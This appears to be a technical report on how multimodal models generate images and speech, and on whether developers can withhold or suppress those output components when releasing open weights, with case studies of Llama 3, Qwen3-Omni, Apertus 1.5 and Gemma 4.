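# Separable architecture and the withholding of image and speech output from open-weight models

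## How does a multimodal model produce an image or a voice?

A multimodal model is a neural network that handles more than one kind of data, most often text together with images or sound. Most such models grew out of large language models, which take in a sequence of text fragments called tokens and repeatedly predict the next one. A model that also takes in images or audio can describe a photograph or transcribe a phone call, and one that also produces them can draw or speak. Developers add image and speech output in several different ways, and what they can withhold from a public release depends on which they use. In some models, a, separate component makes the image or the voice, and the developer can leave it out when publishing the model. In others, largely the same weights (the numbers a network learns in training) produce both images and text.

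The middle of every such model is a transformer, the standard network for language, here called the backbone. It processes a sequence of vectors, and at each layer an operation called attention lets every position use information from other positions. The model has to convert a picture into vectors before the backbone can use it, and convert the backbone's output into pixels to produce a picture.

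### From pixels to tokens and back

A colour photograph of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, three per pixel. A model that only has to describe the photograph usually passes it through an encoder, a network that condenses patches of the image into continuous vectors. BAGEL, an open model from ByteDance, does this and then uses a small two-layer network to fit the vectors to the width of the backbone (Deng, Zhu et al., 2025, *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining*). Such vectors are good for recognising what a picture shows, but *UniToken* (Jiao, Qiu et al., 2025) points out that they do not by themselves provide a way to make one.

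A discrete tokenizer works in both directions. Its encoder shrinks the photograph to a coarse grid of vectors and then replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a codebook, a fixed list of vectors that the tokenizer learned in training. *Multimodal Dialogue Response Generation* (2021) gives the rule, which in slightly simplified notation is

z(i, j) = the entry zₖ of the codebook for which ‖ẑ(i, j) − zₖ‖ is smallest,

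where ẑ(i, j) is the encoder's vector at row i and column j of the grid. From then on the index k is all that the model keeps of that patch. A second network, the decoder or detokenizer, looks the entries up again and turns the grid back into pixels.

Meta released Chameleon in 2024 with its image output disabled. Its tokenizer takes images of 512 by 512 pixels and has a codebook of 8,192 entries, each a vector of 256 numbers, according to *Analyzing The Language of Visual Tokens* (2024). Each image becomes 1,024 tokens, according to *Mixture-of-Transformers* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2024). On a square grid of 32 by 32 tokens, each token represents a patch of 16 by 16 pixels. Picking one entry out of 8,192 takes 13 bits, so the tokens for a whole image take up 1,664 bytes, compared with 786,432 for the raw pixels. That is far too little to record every hair or grain of wood, so the detokenizer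 has to supply plausible detail from what it learned in training. This is why it needs trained weights of its own in addition to the list of codes.

The tokenizer limits picture quality regardless of the backbone. *Autoregressive Model Beats Diffusion* (2024), the paper on the image generator LlamaGen, reports that going from 256 to 576 tokens per image improved rFID from 2.43 to 0.99. rFID measures how far a set of reconstructed images lies from the originals, so lower is better. LlamaGen's tokenizer has only about 70 million parameters, roughly one percent of a backbone with 7 billion. But more tokens require more computation. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) faced this tradeoff when they added image and audio input to a Swiss family of open language models. They compared the tokenizers of two earlier multimodal models, Emu3 and Emu3.5, on 350 training images and chose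 Emu3.5's. It needed an average of 2,080 tokens per image, compared with 8,372 for Emu3's, but its reconstructions were 2.7 decibels less accurate, with lettering as the main weakness.

### Drawing with the text vocabulary

Once a picture is a row of code numbers, a backbone can produce one the way it produces a sentence. The developer appends the image codes to the list of text tokens, so that one vocabulary covers both. In Apertus 1.5 the vocabulary has 131,072 text entries, 200 reserved slots (a few of them hold markers such as "an image starts here"), 131,072 image codes and 4,096 audio codes, 266,440 in all. At each step the backbone arrives at a vector h. The output head, its last layer, holds one row of weights wₖ for each entry it can produce, and the product wₖ·h is that entry's score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

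p(k) = exp(wₖ·h) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·h)

The software picks an entry, appends it to the sequence and runs the backbone again. After a start-of-image marker, a model trained to generate images gives nearly all the probability to image codes. The software repeats this cycle 1,024 times for a picture in Chameleon's format, and the detokenizer then converts the finished grid into pixels. The selection method differs slightly between words and pictures. UniToken, which Jiao and colleagues built on Chameleon, always takes the top-scoring token when it answers a question about an image, but draws at random according to the probabilities when it generates one, for variety.

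Training also works the same way for every kind of token. The model learns by raising the probability of the token that actually came next, whether that token stood for a syllable or part of an image. Generation is slow because the model has to produce each token before it can start on the next. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, a survey of the field (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026), reports that Emu3.5 took minutes to produce a single image until its developers adapted it to predict many tokens in parallel, which made it about 20 times faster.

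A model of this type has very few parts that serve only images: the detokenizer, the rows for image codes in the output head, and the matching rows in the table of input vectors. Everything between input and output also serves text. Some developers make slightly more of the model specific to images. Janus, which Jiao and colleagues compare with their own model, has one output head for text and another for image tokens, both on the same backbone.

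### A diffusion head

Other models do without a codebook on the output side. The backbone's output serves as guidance for a diffusion head, a network that begins with random noise and removes it step by step until an image is left. Most systems run this process on a compressed form of the image, called a latent, and leave the conversion between latents and pixels to an autoencoder, a separate pair of encoder and decoder networks. In a widely used variant, known as rectified flow or flow matching, training mixes a clean latent x with random noise ε,

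x(t) = (1 − t)·x + t·ε, with t between 0 and 1,

and the network learns to estimate the difference ε − x from the mixture, the value of t and the guidance. To make a new picture, the software starts at t = 1, where there is only noise, and moves back to t = 0 in small steps, subtracting a fraction of the estimated difference each time. All parts of the image take shape together, and the number of steps does not depend on the number of patches.

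Deng and colleagues describe the usual way of attaching such a head. The language model writes a short run of vectors that summarise what the picture should contain, and a lightweight adapter passes them to a pretrained diffusion model. Training converges quickly and needs little data because both models are already trained. They object that those few vectors must carry everything the language model has computed, including the contents of a long conversation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this arrangement loosely coupled in *UmniBench*, a benchmark for models that both interpret and generate images. In their example, UniPic2, a single linear layer carries the language model's tokens into the diffusion model, and denoising has no influence on the text.

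### A separate branch inside the transformer

A developer can also put the image generator inside the transformer and still give it its own weights. Liang and colleagues proposed the design, which they named Mixture-of-Transformers (MoT). Each kind of token gets its own copy of nearly all the weights in a layer: the feed-forward network, the normalisation, and the matrices that prepare tokens for attention. A token xᵢ of kind m (text, image or speech) yields three vectors,

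Qᵢ = xᵢ·W_Q(m), Kᵢ = xᵢ·W_K(m), Vᵢ = xᵢ·W_V(m),

with matrices that only tokens of that kind use. The layer then pools these vectors and computes attention, softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V, over the whole sequence at once, where d is the length of a K vector. An image token therefore passes through none of the text weights, yet at every layer it can draw on what the text weights have computed. There is no narrow channel of summary vectors between the two.

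BAGEL follows this plan. Deng and colleagues started from Qwen2.5, an existing language model, and duplicated all its trainable weights, giving BAGEL 14 billion parameters, of which 7 billion are active for any one token. One copy, the understanding expert, handles text and the vectors from the image encoder, while the other, the generation expert, handles only latents. The autoencoder comes from the image generator FLUX and was kept frozen. It reduces each side of the 512-pixel photograph by a factor of 8 and stores 16 numbers at each position of the resulting 64 by 64 grid. Grouping the positions two by two gives 1,024 tokens, the same number as in Chameleon, but each token holds 64 continuous numbers instead of one of 8,192 codes. The generation expert removes the noise from these tokens by rectified flow, and the autoencoder's decoder turns them into pixels.

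Which tokens go down which branch varies, and anyone who wants to remove a branch has to know. Wu, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models*, built the same small model with three routings:

- All tokens share one set of weights.
- Text keeps the original language model, while every visual token, including those of pictures the model only has to interpret, goes to a new branch.
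- Text and the pictures to be interpreted stay in the language model, and only the noisy tokens of a picture in the making go to the new branch.

Under routing by modality, deleting the new branch would leave the model unable to interpret images, whereas under routing by task it would lose only the ability to generate them. *WeLM-Image* (2026) describes a recent image model whose design is close to routing by task but not identical. One path handles text and encoder vectors, and another handles latents, both clean and noisy, so a source picture for editing also supplies tokens to the generation path. A language-model head produces the text, and a flow-matching head produces the image.

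These experiments also show that the choice between discrete codes and continuous vectors for image tokens is separate from the choice to give images their own weights, although the two often go together. Liang and colleagues trained MoT models on Chameleon-style codes as well as on diffusion. Conversely, Wu and colleagues' model generates images by flow matching with fully shared weights, and Transfusion, a 2024 model, uses a single transformer to predict words and denoise image patches. A diffusion objective alone therefore doesn't show that a developer could detach the image generator.

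### How a model speaks

A voice passes through similar stages, but the tokenizer for sound is called a codec. If the sentence lasts three seconds, it takes 72,000 numbers at 24,000 samples per second, a common rate. The codec in Apertus 1.5 turns every 600 samples into one code from a codebook of 4,096, so the sentence becomes 120 tokens. Many other codecs use a stack of codebooks, in which the first code gives a rough version of a short slice of sound, the next encodes the remaining error, and so on. Each slice then needs several codes, which a model that writes one token at a time must interleave. Xu and colleagues chose a codec with a single codebook to avoid this.

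Apertus accepts speech but answers only in text. Qwen3-Omni, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, can also answer in speech, and the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes three parts that work in sequence. The Thinker, which is the backbone, takes in text, images, video and sound and writes the answer as text. The Talker, a second transformer, is the speech-token generator. It has access to the conversation and to the Thinker's features for sound and images, and it produces the codes for one slice of speech after another. Code2Wav, a small convolutional network, is the codec decoder, and it converts the codes into a waveform while the Talker is still producing more. In this version the developers stopped feeding the Thinker's internal representation of the text to the Talker. An outside program, such as a safety filter, can therefore change the Thinker's text before passing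 it to the Talker.

Many speech systems first convert speech tokens into a spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy at each frequency over time. A network called a vocoder then turns the spectrogram into a waveform. CosyVoice, a speech generator that An and colleagues discuss, works this way. Its speech tokens determine what the voice says, and a flow-matching module adds timbre and emotion before the final conversion to sound. Code2Wav converts codes directly into a waveform, so it also does the vocoder's job.

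Moshi, a 2024 model, is a speech counterpart to Chameleon. One backbone handles both text and the codes of a codec named Mimi. Its developers trained the early codes of each slice to match the features of a speech-analysis model, so that the early codes carry the content of the speech and the later ones can refine the sound.

### Late, mid and early fusion

Researchers often sort multimodal models by how soon the different kinds of data meet. An and colleagues give a formula for each case. Write mᵢ for an input of kind i, Eᵢ for its encoder and Pᵢ for the layer that fits the encoder's vectors to the language model. Then

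Late fusion = G(LLM(P₁(E₁(m₁)), …, Pₙ(Eₙ(mₙ))))

Mid fusion = Backbone(C(E₁(m₁), …, Eₙ(mₙ)))

Early fusion = Transformer(T(m₁) ∪ … ∪ T(mₙ))

Late fusion attaches separately trained encoders to a finished language model, as in LLaVA, and an output generator G is added at the end. Mid fusion also uses encoders, but an operator C feeds their features into the inner layers of a backbone that processes the modalities jointly. The survey classifies Qwen3-VL as mid fusion. Early fusion uses a common operation T to map all modalities into one shared space from the first layer, and Chameleon and Transfusion are the standard examples.

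Only the formula for late fusion has a term for generating outputs. The other two describe how inputs are combined. An and colleagues treat the depth of fusion and the range of outputs as independent. Of the 43 models in their overview, 16 output only text, including both mid-fusion and early-fusion models. Apertus 1.5 uses early fusion for its inputs but outputs only text. The label "early fusion" therefore doesn't specify how deeply image output is integrated into a model.

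The survey also overstates how far unification has gone. It describes models with matching inputs and outputs as having no separate "perceptors and renderers". But Chameleon, which it lists in that group, depends on a pre-trained tokenizer and its decoder. BAGEL depends on an encoder and a borrowed autoencoder, and Moshi depends on Mimi. The description fits the models of Wu and colleagues much better, since they take in raw patches of 32 by 32 pixels and output pixels without a tokenizer or autoencoder. In most other designs, even tightly integrated ones, a network outside the backbone still produces the final image or sound.

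### Withholding and suppression

Open weights are model parameters that a developer publishes for download. People can run and modify their copies on their own machines, and the developer cannot take the copies back or monitor what people do with them. For a model to be fully open, Xu and colleagues also require open data, code, training recipes and values.

A developer can publish a model without its ability to make images or speech by withholding the capability or suppressing it. Withholding it means releasing the model without the weights that produce the output, such as the detokenizer, diffusion head, generation branch or vocoder. Suppressing it means releasing those weights but masking, altering or retraining them so that they don't produce the output. The simplest mask, which can be added or removed with one line of code, sets the score of every image token to minus infinity before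 the softmax, which makes its probability zero.

The two can occur in one release. Xu and colleagues trained Apertus 1.5 to predict image and audio codes in the first stage, restricted the targets to text in all later stages, and finally removed the rows for image, audio and reserved tokens from the output head. They say the rows had no use because the models only generate text. Removing them did not change the scores of text tokens, since each score depends only on its own token's row. By the definitions above, the missing rows are withheld, but the layers beneath them are public and may retain some of what they learned in the first stage, even after the later training on text.

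A developer can repair a failed suppression in a model that runs on its own servers, but not in copies of an open-weight model that others have already downloaded. A suppressed capability may still be present in the downloaded files, in which case an outsider only has to find a way to switch it back on. If the developer withheld the weights for that capability instead, the outsider has to rebuild them.

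## When can an output capability be cut out of a release?

A developer that wants to publish a model without its image or speech output has to choose which weights to leave out. Whether a good choice exists depends on separability, the degree to which the capability sits in weights that the developer can remove without harming the rest of the model. This report proposes four tests to assess separability more precisely. They are not an established standard, and the evidence used here comes mostly from papers about building better models, not about withholding capabilities.

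1. Removal: can the developer take the part out as a distinct set of weights?
2. Function: do the released functions work without it?
3. Residue: do the remaining weights lack the ability to do its job?
4. Rebuilding: is the part costly to replace?

Anyone who has the model's code can trace the computation to check whether a part can be removed without affecting text output. If nothing the part computes feeds into the scores of text tokens, deleting it leaves every text answer unchanged. Liu and colleagues state that current unified models mainly use separate parameters for understanding and generation, which would make removal easy in almost all of them. Their two examples, BAGEL and UniPic2, do separate the parameters this way, but Chameleon's backbone uses the same weights for both.

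It is harder to judge how much of a capability remains after the cut, because weights can retain an ability that never shows in ordinary use. Making a picture can be split into composition, which settles what goes where, and rendering, which produces the pixels. Some parts of a model only render, and removing them leaves the ability to compose in the remaining weights. Speech can be split similarly into the words, the delivery (timing, intonation, the sound of a particular voice) and the waveform.

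An outsider who wants to replace a withheld part doesn't have to recover the original weights. Any network that takes the same input and does the same job is good enough, so the data and compute needed to reach a given quality depend on how easily people can get training examples and on whether a public network already fits.

### The tests applied to six parts

The entries on rebuilding are expectations based on how each part learns, not measurements.

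| Part | Removal: distinct weights? | Function: does the rest work? | Residue: is the ability gone? | Rebuilding: is it costly? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenizer | Yes | Yes | Rendering gone, composition intact | Probably not, if the encoder ships | Easy to withhold, but much of the capability stays |
| Diffusion head that is a model of its own | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Moderately, less if a public model fits | Separable |
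| Speech-token generator that is a network of its own | Yes | Yes, in text | Delivery gone, words intact | Moderately | Separable |
| Vocoder | Yes | Yes | Only the last step gone | Probably not | Easy to withhold, little effect alone |
| MoT generation branch | Yes | Yes, under routing by task | Mostly, but the other branch may have adapted to it | Yes | Separable, and probably the hardest to replace |
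| Image rows of a shared output head | Yes, if the input table is separate | Yes | No, unless later training erased it | Probably not, if the backbone still predicts image tokens | Weakly separable |

A detokenizer runs only after the backbone has generated a complete grid of image tokens. The model does not use it to answer questions about a photograph, so it can be removed without impairing that ability. But the grid already determines the image's composition, and a backbone released without its detokenizer can still generate one.

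With a diffusion head, much more of the image generation happens outside the backbone. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Janus* that such systems are not truly unified, because the language model relies on an external diffusion model to generate images. That separation is an advantage for a developer who wants to withhold image output, but only if the head is a model of its own. An and colleagues describe Show-o2 as a single transformer with separate heads for text and flow matching, which add few parameters. Deleting such a small head would remove little of what the model learned about images.

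The Talker, Qwen3-Omni's speech-token generator, can be removed and the rest of the model will still work, because the Thinker writes its answer as text whether or not a Talker is present. A separate text-to-speech program could still read the reply aloud, but without the Talker the model loses its own delivery and its ability to respond in kind to a speaker's tone. Some designs have no such network to remove. *LongCat-Next* (2026), by the LongCat Team at the Chinese company Meituan, describes a model whose backbone predicts both text and audio tokens. It does so either in parallel, with the sound a few steps behind the words, or one segment of text at a time followed by the matching sound. The speech-specific weights sit before and after the backbone.

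A vocoder, which turns a spectrogram into a waveform, is the easiest component to remove cleanly, but withholding it gives the least protection because outsiders can replace it. A fixed formula computes the spectrogram of any recording, so every recording outsiders have gives them a training pair. Older signal-processing methods can even estimate a waveform from a spectrogram without a trained network, though at lower quality. If the developer withholds only the vocoder, the released model can still generate the spectrogram, leaving only the conversion to audio.

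Removing the generation branch of an MoT model takes more care, because attention connects it to the other branch at every layer. Information therefore flows in both directions, which is why Liu and colleagues class BAGEL as tightly coupled. But a text token can only attend to tokens in the sequence. When BAGEL interprets a photograph, the image enters as encoder vectors, which the understanding expert processes. If the sequence contains no latents, no step uses the generation expert's matrices, so deleting them does not change the output. The release does lose tasks in which the model attends to latents while writing text, such as a conversation about a picture it is editing.

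Removing BAGEL's generation expert leaves little residue of image generation in the remaining weights, but it may leave some. The understanding expert never processes noisy latents, so it was not trained to remove noise. However, it supplied keys and values to the generation expert throughout joint training, and it may have adapted to make them useful for generation. Rebuilding the missing branch should take a lot of compute, since it has as many parameters as the language model. Deng and colleagues created the generation expert by duplicating a language model, and anyone who downloads the understanding expert could start by duplicating that.

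The image rows of an output head are the opposite case, because they contain many weights but hold little of the ability. In Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues removed 131,072 rows for image codes alone. If the backbone's vector h has 4,096 numbers, a common width for a model of 8 billion parameters, those rows amount to 537 million weights. Removing them raises all the text probabilities slightly and by the same factor, because the softmax sums over fewer terms, so the ratios between them stay the same. Removal works here because Apertus has one table for input vectors and another for output scores. Some language models use a single table for both to save memory, and removing the image rows from it would also make the model unable to take in image tokens.

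### When one tokenizer serves both input and output

Whether an output capability can be cut out often depends on what else the developer has to publish. Some models, such as Chameleon, use the same discrete tokenizer to take in images and to produce them. To keep image input working, the developer must publish the tokenizer's encoder and codebook, which turn an image into codes for the backbone to read. The decoder is the only part of the tokenizer that isn't needed to interpret images.

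The developer can leave the decoder out, but the files that remain specify what a new one has to do. Write c(x) for the grid of codes that the released encoder and codebook assign to an image x. An outsider needs a network D that makes the total of

d(x, D(c(x)))

as small as possible over a large collection of images, where d measures how different two pictures are. The training examples cost almost nothing to make: run the encoder on any image, and the result is the input for which that image is the right answer. Captions, labels and the original decoder are all unnecessary. And because the backbone writes in the same codes, a decoder that works on encoded photographs should also work on what the backbone composes.

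Meituan's developers built their own decoder in just this order. As *LongCat-Next* describes, they first trained the quantizer on top of a vision encoder, froze both, and only then trained a pixel decoder to reconstruct images from the codes. Their objective had three weighted terms:

L = λ₁·L(pixel) + λ₂·L(perceptual) + λ₃·L(align)

Meituan's decoder recovered layout, objects and recognisable content, but its pictures were too smooth. A second network, trained by flow matching, added fine texture. So a developer can train a decoder last, once everything it depends on is fixed. But Meituan had ample resources, and the order of training doesn't show how much a decoder costs.

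A developer might hope to escape the dependency by choosing an encoder that captures meaning and discards appearance. The LongCat results make that look difficult. The encoder behind their tokenizer learned from language-based tasks such as captioning and answering questions about images, not from reconstruction, and its codes still sufficed for a recognisable picture. The paper's explanation lies in the structure of the network. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to its input and does not replace it, so the final features are a sum,

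z = x₀ + F₁(x₀) + F₂(x₁) + … + F_L(x_{L−1}),

in which x₀ is a simple projection of the pixels. Traces of the original image remain in z whatever the later layers compute. In the team's tests, an encoder with random weights even allowed better reconstruction than the same encoder after training. Some information then disappears when the quantizer replaces z with codes, but LongCat-Next stores eight codes for each position, each from a codebook of 16,384 entries. That is 112 bits per position, compared with 13 in Chameleon.

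The Apertus tokenizer presents no such obstacle. According to Xu and colleagues, the developers of Emu3.5 trained this tokenizer purely to reconstruct pixels. A detokenizer that fits the codes of Apertus 1.5 already exists, and Xu and colleagues used it when comparing tokenizers.

The dependency can also exist without discrete codes. In *SEED-X* (2024), the language model learns to output vectors that match an image encoder's embeddings, and a detokenizer adapted from the diffusion model SDXL turns those embeddings into pictures. Because the embeddings connect the two parts, the developers could train the detokenizer separately from the language model, and an outsider who has the encoder can do the same. The developers also found that training only the keys and values in SDXL's network preserved details better than retraining all of it, so most of the diffusion model could stay unchanged.

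The same applies to audio when one tokenizer handles both input and output. In *LongCat-Next*, an encoder taken from the speech recogniser Whisper and an eight-level quantizer convert sound into tokens 12.5 times per second. To turn tokens back into sound, a decoder produces a coarse spectrogram, a flow-matching network refines it, and a vocoder converts the result to audio. A release that accepts audio but doesn't produce it can omit these last three components. It must still include the encoder and quantizer, which anyone can use to turn a collection of recordings into training data for replacements.

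### Separate encoders for input and output

Janus breaks the dependency by using separate visual pathways for interpretation and generation. Its developers, at the Chinese company DeepSeek and two universities, argued that interpretation needs high-level meaning while generation needs fine spatial detail, and that one encoder serves both badly. For interpretation, the SigLIP encoder produces continuous vectors, and a small adaptor fits them to the backbone. For generation, a discrete tokenizer with 16,384 codes converts pictures of 384 by 384 pixels into 576 tokens. The generation pathway also has its own adaptor and output head.

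A release of Janus that could only interpret images would need SigLIP, its adaptor, the backbone and the text head. The developer could withhold the whole generation tokenizer (encoder, codebook and decoder), the generation adaptor and the image head. The published files would then contain no example of an image code, and an outsider could not produce the pairs of images and codes that make it easy to replace the missing part of a shared tokenizer. This makes Janus considerably more separable than Chameleon. But the protection depends on the tokenizer being private as well as separate, and withholding it would have achieved little in the actual model because Janus borrowed its generation tokenizer from LlamaGen, as Jiao and colleagues note.

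A developer can withhold the generation tokenizer only if the released functions don't use it at all, and adding a second encoder doesn't guarantee that. UniToken also has SigLIP, but Jiao and colleagues feed the backbone both SigLIP's vectors and Chameleon's image codes for every picture, whatever the task. Image interpretation relies on both, so the discrete encoder that produces the codes has to be released too.

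A release of Janus has to include its single transformer backbone, because the backbone also produces the text. Generation data made up half of the training mix in both stages that updated it, the main pretraining and the final tuning. In an earlier stage, the Janus developers, Wu and colleagues, froze the language model and trained only the two adaptors and the image head, to give the system a preliminary ability to generate images. An outsider could repeat that procedure on the released backbone, which has since learned to compose images. It is less clear how well this would work with an unfamiliar tokenizer, because the backbone learned to compose images in one particular set of codes.

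Could the two abilities occupy different regions of the shared weights, so that a developer could cut one out after all? Rao and Rachuri (2026), in *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?*, report something that seems to point that way. They studied Janus-Pro, the successor to Janus, while tuning it on pairs of better and worse outputs. For each task they computed the gradient, the direction in which training pushes the shared weights, and then the cosine of the angle between the two:

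cos(g_U, g_G) = g_U·g_G / (‖g_U‖·‖g_G‖)

In the 7-billion-parameter version, the cosine similarity between the two directions averaged −0.0001, so they were practically at right angles. Rao and Rachuri describe the tasks as occupying separate subspaces and found no layer where the pattern differed.

However, two gradients can be at right angles and still involve the same weights. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but both use both coordinates, so deleting either coordinate damages both. The generation gradient in the experiments was also probably mostly noise, because the loss on image preferences settled at 0.691, close to the value for random guessing (ln 2 ≈ 0.693). Noise is nearly at right angles to almost any direction in a space with so many dimensions, so the right angle between the gradients may mean little. Training on both tasks, weighted equally, also eliminated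 the gain in understanding that training on understanding alone had produced.

When Rao and Rachuri tuned the model for understanding only, its image quality hardly changed. A standard measure of how well pictures match their prompts fell by 0.05, well within chance variation. The tuning was light, using 1,300 pairs of answers, but the result suggests that modest training for other purposes would not by itself remove image generation from a shared backbone.

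### Is suppression the only option for shared-token models?

Even when a model generates images with the same weights and vocabulary it uses for text, a developer can usually withhold parts needed for image output rather than only suppress the capability. Such a model usually has a pixel decoder outside the backbone, which the developer can leave out of the release. The developer can often remove the image rows of the output head as well. LongCat-Next has another removable part, a separate network called a DepthTransformer, which produces the several codes for each image position, while text comes from an ordinary head.

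The rule is right about the backbone. If the decoder is removed but the output head is intact, the model can still write out a picture as a list of code numbers, and the user needs only a program to display it. If the image rows are removed too, the model no longer scores image codes, but it still computes h, the vector those scores came from. An outsider can run the released encoder on pictures to get the correct codes, run the backbone on the same sequences to get h at each step, and train new rows to give the correct code a high score. This trains a single layer while the other weights stay frozen, and it works to the extent that h still contains a prediction of the next image token.

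Whether a model's weights retain the ability to generate images depends on its training history. In the first stage of multimodal training, the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus 1.5 was trained on 367 billion tokens of vision data with image codes among the targets, and the 70-billion-parameter version on only 49 billion. Xu and colleagues then trained the smaller model on a further 3.2 trillion tokens and the larger one on 1.6 trillion, with text as the only target. They say this prevents the models from generating anything but text. Someone would have to fit new output rows for the image codes and examine the resulting images to find out whether the weights have also lost the earlier ability.

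Apertus also shows why residue can turn up in models that were never meant to generate images. Xu and colleagues cite a controlled study in which training a model to predict image tokens, before any training on captioned images, improved its image understanding. With about 57 billion image tokens, its score on a document-reading test rose from 0.67 to 0.71. Continuing to predict image tokens during the captioned stage, with the same weight as text, did serious harm. A developer who only wants image understanding therefore has a reason to train a model to predict image tokens at first and to stop doing so when the captioned stage begins.

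TUNA-2 and SenseNova-U1, which An and colleagues describe, take in raw image patches and have neither a conventional image encoder nor an autoencoder, so there is no large pixel decoder to leave out of a release. SenseNova-U1's developers could presumably withhold a generation branch instead, because it is an MoT model. A model that works directly on pixels and also uses one set of weights for everything, like the fully shared variant that Wu, Diao and colleagues built, has only thin layers at its edges that could be removed, so suppressing the output is almost the only choice.

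### A matter of degree

Separability thus comes in degrees. A fully shared pixel model has very little of it. A token model with a shared tokenizer has somewhat more, since the developer can withhold its decoder. With a Janus-style model, the developer can also withhold the whole generation tokenizer. With an MoT model that routes by task, the developer can withhold half of the parameters, and with an external diffusion head or a Talker, nearly everything specific to the output. A model's place in this order depends on more than its type of architecture. Two developers could publish the same shared-token design, one with a public tokenizer and an intact output head, the other with a private decoder and no image rows in the output head. Outsiders would have more work to do to restore image output in the second model.

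Withholding an output capability requires some separability, because the developer must be able to remove the part that produces it and still have a working model. Separability is not enough to make withholding effective, though, because outsiders may be able to replace the missing part. A developer can remove a vocoder without touching anything else because it has one simple job and a standard input, but for the same reasons anyone can train another or try an existing one. Narrow, well-documented connections between parts make both removal and replacement easier. The MoT branch seems to be a partial exception. The developer can delete it without affecting text, but an off-the-shelf image generator would not fit in its place because the branch connects to the backbone at every layer. Even then, withholding is effective only while a replacement costs more than outsiders are willing to spend.

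## Which models have been released without their image or speech generator?

Many open-weight models take in images or sound but answer only in text. This report counts a release as withholding only if the developer trained an image or speech generator and then left it out. For most of these models, there is no sign that the developer ever built one. Withholding is hard to establish from outside because the published files show which parts are missing but not whether the developer trained them, and developers have little reason to describe a part that users can't download.

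The clearest case is Llama 3, for which Meta built a speech generator in 2024 but did not release it. Alibaba left the speech-generating Talker out of two of its three Qwen3-Omni models but published it with the third. There is no public evidence that the developers of Google's Gemma 4 and Meta's Muse Glimmer, both from 2026, held back a generator.

| Release | Output as released | Did the developer leave out a trained generator? | Reason given |
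|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (2024) | Text | Yes, for speech | Still under development |
| Qwen3-Omni Instruct (2025) | Text, speech | No | |
| Qwen3-Omni Thinking and Captioner (2025) | Text | Yes, but the Talker is public in Instruct | None in the model descriptions |
| Emu3.5 (2025) | Text, images, video | No | |
| LongCat-Next (2026) | Text, images, speech | No | |
| Gemma 4 (2026) | Text | No evidence of one | |
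| Apertus 1.5 (2026) | Text | Only the output rows for image and audio codes | The rows had no use |
| Muse Glimmer (2026) | Text | No evidence of one | |

### Llama 3's speech generator

Meta published the Llama 3.1 language models in July 2024. The accompanying paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, also describes experiments in which Meta added image, video and speech modules by late fusion. These modules handle input, except for a text-to-speech system that starts producing audio while the language model is still generating text. The system uses Llama 3's internal vectors to determine how to read out written forms such as dates and numbers, and to predict rhythm and intonation. Meta based it on a proprietary speech system and did not retrain the language model to produce speech.

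Meta released only the text models that July, saying the multimodal versions were still under development. In September 2024, it released Llama 3.2 models that accept images, but these output only text, and Meta did not release the speech generator with them. Meta may have had a commercial reason to keep its voice system proprietary, but it did not give one.

Meta never trained Llama 3 itself to speak, so the released weights contain no leftover speech ability to recover. For the same reason, any text-to-speech program can read the model's answers aloud. Leaving out Meta's speech generator therefore deprived outsiders only of the finer intonation it produced by using the model's internal vectors. That intonation matters for a polished voice assistant, but its absence hardly limits misuse.

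### Qwen3-Omni with and without the Talker

Alibaba released three versions of Qwen3-Omni in September 2025, all under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. According to Qwen, the Alibaba team behind the models, the Instruct version contains both the Thinker, which writes the answer, and the Talker, which voices it, while the Thinking and Captioner versions contain only the Thinker. Thinking writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Captioner produces detailed descriptions of recordings.

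The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* describes how Alibaba trained the Talker in four stages. The team began with hundreds of millions of speech examples, then used cleaner data to reduce errors that the first set had caused. It next trained the Talker on pairs of better and worse speech samples, and finally tuned it to particular speakers. The published Instruct model offers three voices, named Ethan, Chelsie and Aiden.

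The parts that produce speech account for slightly less than a tenth of the model's parameters. The Talker has 3 billion, a module that fills in the remaining codes for each slice of sound has 80 million, and Code2Wav has 200 million. The Thinker has 30 billion, and the encoders for sound and images add about 1.2 billion.

Captioner is the clearest example of removal, because Qwen made it by fine-tuning Instruct, which has a Talker. Qwen says Captioner accepts a single recording and no text prompt. It therefore can't hold a conversation and has no obvious use for a voice, which is probably why Qwen removed the Talker.

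Qwen's descriptions of the models don't explain why Thinking has no Talker, but speed may be one reason. The technical report gives a theoretical delay of 234 milliseconds before Instruct starts to speak in response to audio input. A model that first writes out a long chain of reasoning cannot begin its spoken answer nearly as quickly. Memory may be another reason, since Qwen lists a minimum of 78.85 GB for Instruct to process a 15-second video and 68.74 GB for Thinking. Safety is an unlikely motive, because anyone who downloads Instruct gets the Talker.

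It is also debatable whether releasing Thinking without a Talker counts as withholding, since Alibaba may never have trained one for it. A Talker fitted to one Thinker's features for sound and images might work less well with another whose features have changed in later training. But because the Talker receives the answer as plain text, someone could probably use the Instruct Talker to read out Thinking's answers. At most, then, Alibaba left out of one download a part that it offered in another.

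Users can also switch off the Talker in their own copy of Instruct with a single command after loading the model. This leaves text as the only output and, according to Qwen, saves about 10 GB of memory.

Qwen's instructions also show why a missing function is poor evidence of missing weights. When the team wrote them, the server mode of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, supported only the Thinker. Anyone using Instruct this way would have received only text, although the files included the speech weights. Qwen promised support for audio output in the near future.

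In 2025, Alibaba withheld two models, Flash-Instruct and Flash-Thinking. The technical report gives results for both and describes them as in-house variants with better performance and support for various dialects, but neither is among the three public releases. Alibaba withheld them whole, so they are not examples of a model released without its generator.

### Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer

Google offers Gemini models that produce images through its own services, while its open-weight Gemma 4 models produce only text. An and colleagues list two versions of Gemma 4 from April 2026. The larger, with 31 billion parameters, accepts text, images and video. The smaller, E4B, also accepts sound. Gemma and Gemini are separate models, and no public evidence shows that Google trained Gemma 4 to make images, so the difference in output does not establish that Google removed an image generator before release.

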